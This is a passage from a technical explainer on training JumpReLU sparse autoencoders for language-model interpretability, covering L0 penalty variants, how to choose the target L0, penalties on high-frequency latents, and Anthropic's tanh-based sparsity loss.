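The factor of four makes no difference once λ is tuned, but it matters to anyone who reuses λ from linear runs. When λ equals μ, L0 settles 25% above the target under the printed formula, and would settle at twice the target if the formula were rewritten to match the explanation. Getting L0 within 1% of the target with the printed formula requires a λ of about 25μ. The two target penalties are otherwise the same function, and the 2024 version with λ = 1 and T = 50 equals the Gemma Scope 2 version with λ = 0.01.

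### Squaring before or after averaging

The linear penalty gives the same result whether the code averages L0 over the batch first or computes the penalty on every token and averages afterwards. With a square, the order matters:

E[(L0 − T)²] = (E[L0] − T)² + Var(L0)

The left side is the per-token version, which adds the variance of L0 between tokens to the per-batch version. If the target is 50 and half the tokens in a batch have 20 active latents while the other half have 80, the average is on target and the per-batch penalty is zero. The per-token penalty, in the 2024 form with λ = 1, is 0.36, or 36% of the activations' mean squared norm, compared with about 0.03 for the entire linear penalty at this L0.

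A per-token square therefore pushes every token towards the same number of active latents. TopK enforces this outright, and DeepMind chose JumpReLU partly to avoid it, so this version of the penalty loses part of JumpReLU's advantage. Some variation remains because each latent's threshold is the same on every token, so training can only even out the counts by penalizing latents differently. With the same settings, if a latent's borderline firings fall on tokens with 60 active latents, each one adds 0.008 to the penalty, about 13 times the usual 0.0006. If they fall on tokens with 40 active latents, each one lowers the penalty by 0.008, even if it removes no error. Training therefore removes some latents from tokens that need many and adds unnecessary ones to simple tokens.

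The variance term also lowers the average L0. If the standard deviation of L0 is a fixed share c of its mean, the per-token penalty is smallest at a mean of T/(1 + c²), which is about 46 for c = 0.3 and T = 50. A run with the per-batch penalty should settle slightly above its target, so if a run settles well below, we can suspect that the square is taken per token.

The published descriptions don't make clear whether the groups penalized each token's L0 or the average L0 across tokens. Both papers define the penalty for a single activation, which taken literally means per token. But McDougall and colleagues introduce theirs as a way to target an expected sparsity, which suggests an average. The pseudocode in the 2024 paper computes each token's loss before averaging, but it covers only the linear penalty, for which the order makes no difference.

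A two-token test can show whether a library averages the number of active latents across tokens before squaring or squares each token's deviation from the target first. If the target is 2 and the tokens have one and three active latents, the 2024 penalty should be zero when the code averages first and 0.25λ when it squares first. Averaging first is the safer default. With 4,096 tokens and a standard deviation of 15 active latents between them, the batch average is accurate to about 0.2 latents, and every firing in the batch is penalized equally. A linear penalty with some λ could then have produced the same finished SAE.

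### Tuning λ while the SAE trains

The remaining method keeps an ordinary penalty and changes its coefficient, λ, during training. For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a controller that adjusts λ automatically until L0 reaches a target. They used it for both L1 and JumpReLU SAEs so that they could compare architectures at equal sparsity, with L0 from 15 to 45 and five random seeds at each value.

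A squared penalty pushes on L0 only while L0 differs from the target T, so some gap has to remain. A controller that keeps changing λ for as long as there is a gap can close it completely, but it may overshoot because L0 responds to λ with a delay. Under DeepMind's procedure, L0 may barely move for hundreds of millions of tokens, and the controller will keep raising λ during that time. By the time the thresholds catch up, λ is far too high and L0 falls below the target. Limiting how fast λ can change, or switching the controller on only once the thresholds have climbed, should reduce the overshoot.

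Another option is to change the target L0 during training. McDougall and colleagues built their multi-layer models from trained single-layer ones, so L0 started much higher than they wanted. They set the initial target high and lowered it over 50,000 steps to keep fine-tuning stable.

### A target that training missed

In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, the JumpReLU SAEs that missed their target L0 of 256 used the 2024 penalty. They had 2,048 latents and were trained on the activations of a one-layer language model. The researchers varied the initial strength of the noise they added to the pre-activations.

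| Initial noise (standard deviation) | Final L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| none | 270 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 270 | 78% |
| 0.14 | 268 | 71% |
| 0.17 | 319 | 68% |
| 0.22 | 331 | 63% |
| 0.37 | 203 | 47% |
| 0.61 | 122 | 34% |

Each row averages 5 or 13 seeds, and L0 varied by no more than about 6 between seeds, so the large misses aren't due to chance. Even without noise, L0 ended 5% above the target, which is the direction of error that taking the square per batch should produce.

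The paper's explanation for the two low values, that thresholds adjust too slowly, doesn't account for the 319 and 331. Those may occur because most latents are below threshold on most tokens, so moderate noise lifts more of them above it than it pushes below. The runs were also very short, at 10,000 steps of 1,024 tokens, about 1% as many steps as the shortest Gemma Scope runs. With more steps, the thresholds might have adjusted enough.

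### What goes wrong when L0 is too low

Most SAE papers treat L0 as a free choice, plotting reconstruction against L0 and leaving readers to pick a point. *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026) argues that there is a correct value and that most public SAEs have an L0 below it.

Their evidence starts with synthetic activations, where they know the true features. The smallest model has five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly. They then started a second SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature. With negative correlations, these latents took on a negative part of it instead, and with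 no correlation there was no mixing. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

An example from the paper's appendix shows why this improves reconstruction. Suppose there are two features of size 1, and at most one latent may fire. Feature A occurs alone on 40% of tokens, both features occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. With one latent for each feature, the SAE misses B whenever both are present, so its mean squared error is 0.4. Tilting the first latent to a 60:40 mixture of A and B lowers the error to 0.154, even though A no longer has its own direction. One latent for A and one for the sum of A and B would reconstruct everything perfectly, with no separate direction for B.

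The larger synthetic model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. (The printed firing probabilities fall evenly from 0.345 to 0.05 and add up to 9.9, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.) At an L0 of 11, the SAE again learned the true features. At 18, it learned many of them but distorted others. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were the worst.

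To compare the loss of the true features with that of the trained SAE's mixed latents, the researchers gave an SAE the true features and limited it to the same L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 samples was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. Better optimisation would not help here, because the wrong dictionary has the lower loss.

They also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum when some tokens have more active features than the SAE can use. The proof covers a simplified TopK SAE without biases. In that setting, adding a positive share of a missing feature to a latent always improves reconstruction, whether or not the two are correlated, but in the experiments uncorrelated features didn't mix and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The decoder bias probably explains the difference. It can supply a missing feature's average contribution,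 so a latent can improve reconstruction only by predicting deviations from that average, which follow the correlation.

When a JumpReLU threshold switches off the latent for a weak feature that is present, the decoder can reduce the reconstruction error by adding that feature's direction to a correlated latent that does fire. This can happen whether or not the number of active latents per token is fixed. Applying the L0 penalty only to the thresholds doesn't prevent it, because the encoder and decoder then train on reconstruction alone.

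If the latents are mixtures of features, adding one latent's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour alters several features at once. Some of those combinations may never occur in real text. The researchers suspect this partly explains why such steering has often disappointed.

### The case against sparsity–fidelity plots

The comparison at an L0 of 5 is also a reason not to rank SAE designs the usual way, by plotting reconstruction error against L0. At every L0 below the true one, the trained SAE has lower error than the true dictionary, so a method that recovered the correct features would look bad and readers would discard it.

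The argument applies only below the true L0. In the synthetic model, the true dictionary reconstructs the data almost perfectly once it can use all 11 features, so it wouldn't look worse on the plot at that L0 or above. Even below the true L0, a better score doesn't always mean more mixing, because a design can also improve its score by reducing shrinkage or false firings. But the DeepMind comparisons on Gemma 2 9B mostly concern SAEs with an L0 of 150 or less. If the right value there is around 200, the small differences between designs were mostly measured where good reconstruction is weakest as evidence of good latents.

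### Starting too high is safer than starting too low

The researchers also changed L0 during training with the 50-feature model, moving it steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps and holding it there for another 5,000. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 still learned the right features, but one that started at 2 kept many wrong ones. Their explanation is that latents learned at a low L0 are well adapted to it and sit in a local minimum, whereas too high an L0 doesn't pull latents as strongly towards a particular wrong solution.

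JumpReLU training normally approaches its target L0 from above, which is the safer direction, because it starts with thousands of active latents and reduces the number. The result still suggests that letting L0 dip too low along the way could be harmful, as might happen if a controller adjusts the penalty too quickly. Raising L0 on an SAE that has already finished training at a low value may not repair it, although the experiment used a toy model and allowed only 5,000 steps for recovery.

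### Detecting a bad L0 from the decoder

A language model's true features are unknown, so the researchers looked for a sign of mixing in the SAE itself. If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their decoder directions are more similar than they should be. They measured this by averaging the absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions over all pairs. In the 50-feature model, the average was lowest at the true L0, and it was still lowest near the true L0 when they squeezed the features into 40 dimensions to make them overlap.

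The average absolute cosine similarity between latents' directions works best for detecting heavy mixing. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions already have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. If every latent contained a shared direction with weight 0.2, the average would more than double. With a weight of 0.05, it would rise by less than 1%, which would be hard to see in a noisy sweep.

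Automatically adjusting L0 during training to lower this measure worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The measure is nearly flat just above the correct L0, and the decoder takes many steps to respond to a change, so it is easy to overshoot into the harmful region.

JumpReLU SAEs showed the same minimum on the 50-feature data. Their L0 also stayed close to 11 on its own over a wide range of sparsity coefficients, which can't happen with BatchTopK. These runs used Anthropic's variant, which has a different sparsity loss, so DeepMind's procedure may behave differently.

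The rule that a latent should fire if its squared size exceeds λ does give one reason to expect a plateau in L0. If real features fire at strengths of 0.8 or more and interference stays below 0.2, any λ between 0.04 and 0.64 separates them, so L0 doesn't change across that sixteenfold range. If strengths run continuously down to zero, there is no such plateau. Plotting L0 against λ takes little extra work for anyone who has already run a sweep. A flat stretch would suggest that the data have a natural L0.

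### Around 200 for Gemma 2 2B?

On real models, the researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens and three seeds per L0. They tested the latents on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a simple classifier predicts a labelled property of a text from only a few latents. Scores peaked at an L0 of around 200 in both models, just above the point where decoder similarity starts to climb steeply.

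In one comparison of BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, trained on a billion tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, decoder similarity was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Both did poorly on probing at a low L0, but at a high L0 JumpReLU's probing performance declined much less than BatchTopK's.

In the BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, some latents looked cleaner than those at an L0 of 200, while others looked more mixed. The researchers suspect that the setting was too high for some latents and too low for others. Separate thresholds can ease this problem, which can occur even when the average L0 is correct.

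"Sparse but Wrong" puts the right L0 for one layer at 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs it surveys have an L0 below 100. The Gemma Scope 2 targets, which are for different models, range from 10 to 150.

### How far the argument reaches

All the synthetic results assume that true features exist and that each is a fixed direction that is either present or absent, so a true L0 exists by definition. In a language model, some features may be curved or circular, and others may fade out gradually, so the number present depends on how one counts them. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only linear features, and reply that SAEs fail even in this favourable case. That is a fair defence of the claim that a low L0 causes mixing, but it doesn't establish that a real model has one correct L0.

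Even with ideal features, the best L0 depends on the SAE. When the researchers gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 synthetic features, the best L0 was 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common, and some mixing remained. On SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 features and a true L0 of 34, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 of about 25 suited most designs of SAE with 4,096 latents. No L0 gave SAE latents an F1 score above about 0.88 as detectors of the true features, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained directly on the activations. An L0 of 200 chosen for an SAE with 32,768 latents may therefore not suit one with a million.

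The probing peak is the stronger evidence for language models because it doesn't depend on true features, but it has another possible explanation. On SynthSAEBench, raising L0 increased both the share of true cases that latents detected and the number of false positives. A score that combines the two can peak at an intermediate L0 even if that isn't the number of features present. The scores at layer 12 also differ by less than a tenth across the plot. At layer 5 of Gemma, the decoder measure is nearly flat over a wide range around its minimum, so it can rule out very low L0 values but can't single out 200. The researchers recommend the measure mainly for detecting an L0 that is too low, alongside other tests where those exist.

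Automated interpretability scores don't settle the matter either. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs with a higher L0 reconstructed Gemma 3 1B better, but that L0 had no significant effect on how well a language model could explain their latents. If low-L0 latents mix features badly, they might be expected to score lower. Perhaps the mixing in these SAEs is mild, or perhaps an explanation that fits a latent's main feature can score well even if it misses the others.

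It makes sense to extend a sweep at sites like these to higher L0 values. A range of 20 to 150 would miss the values where probing worked best on Gemma 2 2B, and adding runs at about 200 and 300 would cover them. If the SAE is for a particular task, performance on that task is a better guide to the final choice than the reconstruction curve.

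## Latents that fire on too many tokens

An L0 target sets the average number of latents that fire per token, but not how often each latent fires. Most latents in a trained JumpReLU SAE fire rarely, but a few fire on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers call these high-frequency latents.

### What the 2024 comparison found

In the 2024 JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured how often each latent fired over about 10 million tokens in 131,000-latent SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs consistently had more high-frequency latents than Gated SAEs, and JumpReLU SAEs had about as many as TopK SAEs or fewer. The sparsest SAEs of every design had almost none.

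The Gated SAEs' advantage depends on the cutoff for calling a latent frequent. When the cutoff was firing on 1% of tokens instead of 10%, they had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more among the SAEs with the best reconstruction.

High-frequency latents never made up more than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 79 latents, but they could be a much larger share of the latents active on a given token. If 79 latents each fire on 10% of tokens, about 8 of them are active on an average token, and if they each fire on 30%, about 24 are. The SAEs in this comparison had an L0 below 100, so these latents could make up a tenth or even a quarter of those a researcher sees on an average token. They also tend to be the hardest to explain.

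### Why an L0 penalty permits them

Let ω be a latent's firing frequency, the share of tokens on which it fires. The average L0 is the sum of all the latents' frequencies, so the average penalty is

λ Σ ω_i

The L0 penalty depends only on the total number of activations, so one latent that fires on 50% of tokens adds 0.5λ to the average loss, the same as fifty latents that fire on 1% each. TopK SAEs have the same limitation, because k also fixes only the total.

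For some directions, a high-frequency latent reduces the squared error by much more than it adds to the L0 penalty. Suppose a direction has a typical size of 0.1 on nearly every token, on the unit scale. A latent for it removes about 0.01 of squared error each time it fires, which is about 17 times the penalty for firing at λ = 6×10⁻⁴, the value used in the earlier examples. Training will keep such a latent however often it fires.

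An L1 penalty also penalizes how strongly a latent fires, which may be why Gated SAEs have fewer latents that fire on too many tokens. One of the designers guessed that an L1 penalty would remove them from JumpReLU SAEs too, but the team hadn't tested this. L1 also gave a worse trade-off between L0 and reconstruction.

### A price that rises with frequency

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a remedy in March 2025, in a collection of short research notes from Google DeepMind. They replaced the L0 penalty with

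λ Σ ω_i (1 + ω_i/ω₀)

where ω_i is now the latent's frequency in the current batch, and ω₀ is a new setting, the frequency scale. The 1 in the brackets gives the ordinary L0 penalty. The other term grows with the square of the frequency and equals the ordinary one when ω_i = ω₀. They tried ω₀ = 0.1 and ω₀ = 0.01.

Differentiating with respect to ω_i gives the price of one more firing:

λ(1 + 2ω_i/ω₀)

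The new penalty coefficient replaces λ in the threshold's gradient, and the rest of the training method stays the same. In the idealised case, the threshold now settles at the square root of this coefficient instead of at √λ.

| Firing frequency | Price, ω₀ = 0.1 | Price, ω₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.02λ | 1.2λ |
| 1% | 1.2λ | 3λ |
| 10% | 3λ | 21λ |
| 50% | 11λ | 101λ |

The latent that fires on 50% of tokens and the fifty that each fire on 1% no longer incur the same total penalty. With ω₀ = 0.1, the penalty is 3λ for the single latent and 0.55λ for the fifty combined.

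A penalty of λ Σ ω_i² would be simpler and would need no frequency scale, but each firing would add 2λω_i to the penalty, which is close to zero for a rare latent. Smith and colleagues point out that it leads to a dictionary with few latents that fire very rarely or very often, because for a given average frequency it minimises the spread of frequencies. Keeping the linear term ensures that every firing adds at least λ.

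As with the penalty on total L0, the code should average over the batch before squaring. On a single token, a latent's frequency is either 0 or 1, and squaring leaves it unchanged. A penalty computed token by token would therefore be an ordinary L0 penalty with a coefficient 11 times as large for ω₀ = 0.1, or 101 times as large for ω₀ = 0.01. Small batches cause a milder version of this problem, because random variation in the batch frequency adds roughly λ/(Nω₀) to the penalty for each firing, where N is the batch size. With ω₀ = 0.01, this is about 2% of λ for a batch of 4,096 tokens, but a batch of 100 tokens would double the penalty per firing for rare latents. A program that splits a batch across many chips should therefore combine the frequencies before squaring them.

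The frequency scale isn't a ceiling. Take a latent in the idealised case, with the same λ and with pre-activations spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. As the threshold rises the latent fires less, which lowers its price again, so the two settle together:

| Penalty | Resting threshold | Fires on | Share of the positive signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 only | 0.024 | 38% of tokens | 1.5% |
| ω₀ = 0.1 | 0.057 | 22% of tokens | 18% |
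| ω₀ = 0.01 | 0.088 | 6% of tokens | 68% |

The last column gives the squared size of the positive pre-activations that fall below the threshold, as a share of the total. With ω₀ = 0.1, the latent still fires on more than 20% of tokens. With ω₀ = 0.01, it fires on less than 10%, but most of what it used to reconstruct is lost unless other latents reconstruct it. A latent with a stronger direction would keep firing often at smaller values of ω₀. In a real run, one would also lower λ to keep L0 the same, which would weaken the effect.

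### Scoring latents by how often they fire

To judge the result, Smith and colleagues needed an interpretability score sensitive to high-frequency latents. In the usual automated method, a language model writes an explanation of a latent from sample texts, including some on which the latent doesn't fire. The model then uses the explanation to estimate the latent's maximum activation in each of a second set of texts. The latent's score, s, is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values, and the SAE's score is the unweighted average of its latents' scores.

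In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, 79 bad ones barely change the plain average score. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd SAE in which most latents each recognise one pair of adjacent tokens, while a small group of always-active latents does all the reconstruction. Say 3,584 of its 131,072 latents are always active and score zero, while the others score 0.9 and each fire once in 100,000 tokens. The plain average is then 0.88, although practically everything that fires is unexplained.

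Their alternative weights each latent by its frequency:

Σ ω_i s_i / Σ ω_i

This is the expected score of a randomly chosen firing, which is about 0.0003 for the absurd SAE. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages.

Any bias in the test also affects the weighted score. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens is active somewhere in almost every passage, so the model that explains it is given few passages where it is inactive. The model then has to predict how strongly the latent fires, which is probably harder than predicting whether it fires at all. This may explain some of the gap between frequent and rare latents.

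### What the penalty changed

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents from scratch on instruction-tuning data, at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAEs trained with the new penalty to standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs. As in the original method, only the thresholds received a gradient from the penalty.

Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard penalty, as expected when training no longer minimises L0 itself, but it still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspected that Gated SAEs might already be close to the best reconstruction possible without high-frequency latents. If so, removing those latents from a JumpReLU SAE would have eliminated its lead, but at this one site it kept most of it.

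The new penalty removed the high-frequency end of the histogram and left the rest looking much the same, especially with ω₀ = 0.1. This fits the penalty table, where a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens is penalized only 2% more than before at that setting.

The interpretability results depended on how the scores were averaged. The plain average showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher at some sparsity levels and the JumpReLU variants slightly lower. In the frequency-weighted average, nearly all the SAEs scored lower as L0 rose. Scores for SAEs with the new penalty fell at first, then rose, and Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for the rise. On this measure, the new penalty usually beat the standard one at high L0, while Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0.

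More frequent latents scored worse on average at every sparsity level, but even with ω₀ = 0.01, some of the frequent latents that remained were interpretable. This is evidence against treating high frequency as a fault in itself.

### Gemma Scope 2 removes them all

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues kept the quadratic penalty on total L0 and added a separate penalty on high-frequency latents. An aggressive version removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They checked this in residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 3 models of several sizes, at several depths, over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

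When L0 is at its target, the penalty on total L0 does not discourage another firing, so the frequency penalty can move firings from common latents to rarer ones without changing the total. McDougall and colleagues describe the frequency penalty in words, without a formula or coefficient, so anyone who wants to copy the result has to find the strength by trial. They also don't report how much it worsened reconstruction.

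Even when no remaining latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, the more frequent latents in the 1B model's SAEs were still slightly harder to explain. The 10% cutoff is therefore a convention, and interpretability declines gradually with frequency on both sides of it.

### Whether they should be removed

Some quantities that a language model represents are relevant on every token, such as the position in a sentence. If the model stores such a quantity along a fixed direction, an accurate dictionary should contain a latent that fires on every token. If each latent could fire on at most 10% of tokens, the dictionary would need at least ten latents to represent that quantity on every token.

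The most complete evidence that such directions exist comes from Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took an SAE trained at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the subspace spanned by its high-frequency latents from the activations. A new SAE trained on what was left developed almost no high-frequency latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE did develop high-frequency latents. Longer training didn't reduce their number.

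The frequent latents therefore come from the activations, not from an accident of training. The SAEs in this experiment were TopK, but the L0 arithmetic also applies to JumpReLU SAEs. The experiment doesn't show whether the subspace holds a few signals that are always present or a mixture of many rare ones. Either would make an SAE represent it with frequently firing latents.

Most high-frequency latents also turned out to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's output can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score. For each latent, it is the largest value, over all other latents, of

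cos(encoder rows) × cos(decoder directions)

Two opposite latents have both cosines near −1, so their score is near 1. Most high-frequency latents, particularly those firing on more than 30% of tokens, scored above 0.9. Near-duplicates would also score high, but Sun and colleagues found none. The pattern held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs and for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2.

They then tried to work out what these latents do in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Some follow the token's position in the sentence, paragraph or context. At layer 25, close to the output, about a fifth promote or suppress tokens that start with a particular letter. For about 40% at that layer, an unusually large share of the encoder row, more than a fifth, lies in ten directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing the direction of some of these latents changed the uncertainty of the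 model's predictions much more than removing a random latent's direction did. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the scaling in the model's final normalisation step, which suggests that the model uses these latents' directions to adjust its confidence.

One group, in the middle layers, seems to change meaning from one text to the next. In one document, the two latents in a pair tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair tracked healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and had a language model judge which concept the resulting text matched. It rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same document, and 53% to 80% when given examples from other documents. If these latents do change meaning between texts, any single written explanation of them will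 fail, and a low automated score is little evidence about whether the model uses them.

Anthropic's Chen and Batson reached a similar view in the April 2025 *Circuits Updates*, using a different kind of dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. They inspected its ten most frequent features and found plausible interpretations for six, including newlines, commas and content words. They were surprised that such a large dictionary hadn't split these into rarer features. The features didn't form opposite pairs, but there was no strong reason to expect them to, because a transcoder models a computation instead of reconstructing an activation.

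Some high-frequency latents may still not be worth keeping. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of them and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. An SAE could also find the right subspace but divide it along the wrong directions. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that SAEs trained from different random starts agreed on the subspace but not on the individual latents, so it is risky to base an argument on any one of them.

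The other serious objection is that the penalty may only hide the problem. Suppose a latent fires on 40% of tokens and ω₀ = 0.1, giving a penalty of 2λ. If training replaces it with eight latents that share its decoder direction and each fire on a different 5% of tokens, L0 stays the same and the total penalty falls to 0.6λ. The histogram would look better, but nothing in the loss requires the eight latents to be easier to understand than the original.

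Smith and colleagues raised both objections when they published the penalty. They said it was unclear whether removing high-frequency latents was the right goal, since some might be meaningful directions that nobody had managed to interpret. They also thought the penalty might be splitting uninterpretable latents into equally uninterpretable ones, and noted that the same could be true of Gated SAEs. They hadn't tested the new SAEs on steering or probing, or combined the penalty with other improvements. Gemma Scope 2 has since used a frequency penalty together with a Matryoshka loss. Rajamanoharan worked on both the penalty and the later study that criticises such penalties, so the criticism comes from within the same group, which has left the question open.

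A reader of the March 2025 notes objected that the new term had no principled basis, whereas an L0 penalty at least relates to how briefly one can describe an activation. The objection has some merit. Recording whether a latent fires takes one bit per token if it fires half the time, but about four bits for fifty independent latents that each fire 1% of the time, yet the new term favors the rarer latents. The reply was that ad hoc training methods often work well, provided the evaluation measures what one cares about. The reader doubted that automated interpretability scores do, and the evidence on latents whose meaning depends on the document supports that doubt.

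A mild penalty with ω₀ = 0.1 seems reasonable for someone who mainly wants to browse the latents active on a text, because it removed many of the latents that fire on too many tokens and made reconstruction only slightly worse. It is harder to justify for tracing how a model computes something, because the directions it suppresses may be part of the computation.

### Checking a trained SAE

The first step is to measure each latent's frequency on a varied sample of text, excluding special tokens. A million tokens from many documents is ample for finding latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. The results to report are the number of these latents and their share of L0, which is the sum of their frequencies divided by L0. The percentage of the dictionary they make up is a poor basis for comparison, because a wider dictionary doesn't necessarily contain more of them. The layer-25 SAE in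 the study by Sun and colleagues had about 105, more than the roughly 79 in the far wider SAEs of 2024.

The next step is to compute antipodality scores, which identify latents that point in nearly opposite directions. A high-frequency latent with a strong opposite partner probably represents one end of a signed quantity, so it makes sense to interpret the two together. It is worth checking whether the projection onto that direction correlates with the token's position or with the uncertainty of the model's prediction before calling the latent noise. Latents with no partner and no such correlation are better candidates for removal.

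Training a second SAE from a different random seed helps show which structure is stable and which is due to chance. Individual high-frequency latents often don't match across seeds even when the subspaces they span do, so it is better to compare the subspaces, using the angles between them. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one combination of width and L0 at selected layers, so its users can run this check without training anything.

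A frequency histogram won't reveal every latent of this unstable kind. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied models in which a few extremely large activations put most of the variance along the first principal component. Autoencoders from different training runs reconstructed that direction with different sets of latents. In Llama 3.1 8B, these latents fired almost only on the first token, so a histogram would show them as rare.

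Latents that fire on too many tokens can still dominate a ranking of which latents matter most to the model. For GPT-2, only 11.5% of the 50 most important latents in a JumpReLU SAE had a match in another run, compared with 76% for Gemma 2 2B. The thresholds in these SAEs followed a schedule, so the numbers may differ for thresholds trained against an L0 penalty. The check is the squared cosine between each latent's decoder direction and the first principal component. In Delisle and Tan's TopK SAEs, latents with a squared cosine between roughly 0.01 and 0.6 almost never recurred, while those above 0.6 recurred in every run.

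If the SAE was trained with a frequency penalty, a clean histogram doesn't show that the problem is gone. One way to check is to train a small SAE at the same site without the penalty, take the directions of its high-frequency latents, and measure how well the penalised SAE reconstructs the activations along them. If it reconstructs them poorly, the penalty has removed the signal. If it reconstructs them well, the next step is to see which latents contribute. A group of latents with similar decoder directions that rarely fire together is probably one frequent latent split into several.

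## Anthropic's variant: sparsity gradients for every parameter

In DeepMind's recipe, with or without a frequency penalty, the sparsity gradient reaches only the thresholds. In January 2025, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published a JumpReLU recipe in which the gradient also reaches the encoder and decoder. They offered the recipe as a starting point for outside groups and said they hadn't extensively tested its parts individually.

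### The loss and the settings

The loss on one activation is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ tanh(c f_i ‖d_i‖) + λ_P Σ max(0, θ_i − z_i) ‖d_i‖

For latent i, f_i is the output, z_i the pre-activation and d_i the decoder direction. The tanh term replaces the L0 count. The last term, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, acts only on latents that aren't firing. It is written here with z_i, but the published formula has f_i.

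| Part | Published setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Activation scale | Mean norm of √n | Lets one λ serve models of different sizes |
| tanh scale c | 4 | Sets how soon the penalty levels off |
| Sparsity coefficient λ | Rises in a straight line from 0 over the whole run, by default to 20 | Brings in the penalty gradually |
| Pre-act coefficient λ_P | 3×10⁻⁶ | Revives silent latents |
| Encoder biases | About 10,000 latents fire per activation at the start | Prevents dead latents |
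| Learning rate | 2×10⁻⁴, falling to zero over the last 20% of steps | Lets the parameters settle |
| Adam's β1 | 0.9 | Averages the gradient over recent steps |
| Gradient clipping | Total norm of at most 1 | Limits the effect of an unusual batch |

Because λ rises until the last step, L0 normally keeps falling throughout training, so a measurement taken halfway through is a poor guide to the final value. L0 approaches that value from above, which is safer than approaching it from below.

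The factor ‖d_i‖ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the outputs and lengthening the decoder directions to match, which a plain L1 penalty allows. This rescaling doesn't change the product f_i‖d_i‖, the length of the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction, so the decoder needs no unit-length constraint.

After training, Anthropic moves these lengths into the encoder so that every decoder direction has length one. The published conversion multiplies the encoder row and bias by ‖d‖ but omits the threshold, which must be multiplied by the same factor. Without that change, a latent with a threshold of 1 and a decoder direction of length 2 would fire when its old pre-activation passed 0.5 instead of 1.

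### How tanh stands in for a count

Let g be the length f‖d‖. With c = 4, the penalty for one latent is λ·tanh(4g), and its slope is 4λ/cosh²(4g).

| g | tanh(4g) | Slope of tanh(4g) | Downward push on g at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.380 | 3.42 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 0.964 | 0.283 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.0054 | 0.11 |

A latent that contributes a length of 1 or more adds nearly the full penalty for one firing, and making it stronger adds almost nothing more. Ten latents at 0.1 add a total of 3.8, whereas one latent at 1 adds 1.0. Under L0 the penalties would be 10 and 1, and under L1 they would be equal. The penalty is therefore a smooth substitute for L0 rather than a direct L0 objective. It behaves like L0 for strong firings and like L1 for very weak ones.

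The L1-like part can still shrink magnitudes. For a single latent with true length a, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

a − g = 2λ/cosh²(4g)

At λ = 20, a latent that ends up at g = 1 is 0.05 too small, and one that ends up at g = 1.5 is only 0.001 too small. By the formula, a latent would need a true length of 3.3 to end up at g = 0.5, so the penalty pushes a latent whose true length is near 0.5 towards zero.

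In the ideal case, this shrinkage hardly matters by the end of training. Firing lowers the loss only if a² exceeds the penalty, which at λ = 20 means a length above about 4.5, where tanh is flat. The shrinkage therefore falls almost entirely on firings whose removal would lower the loss. Earlier in training, it can affect useful firings. When λ is only 0.2, one percent of the way through, firing a latent with a true length of 0.5 still lowers the loss, but the loss is lowest when the output is about 0.46.

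Real latents overlap, and their thresholds may settle well below 4.5, so the distribution of g in a finished SAE is worth plotting. If g is below 1 for many firings, shrinkage is probably still present.

The setting c = 4 also depends on Anthropic's activation scale. For activations with 3,584 entries, the equivalent on DeepMind's unit scale is about 240. Keeping c = 4 on that scale would leave tanh in its nearly linear range, making the penalty close to the L1 penalty that JumpReLU training was meant to avoid. A firing of length 0.05 would add 0.20λ to the loss, and one of length 0.1 would add 0.38λ.

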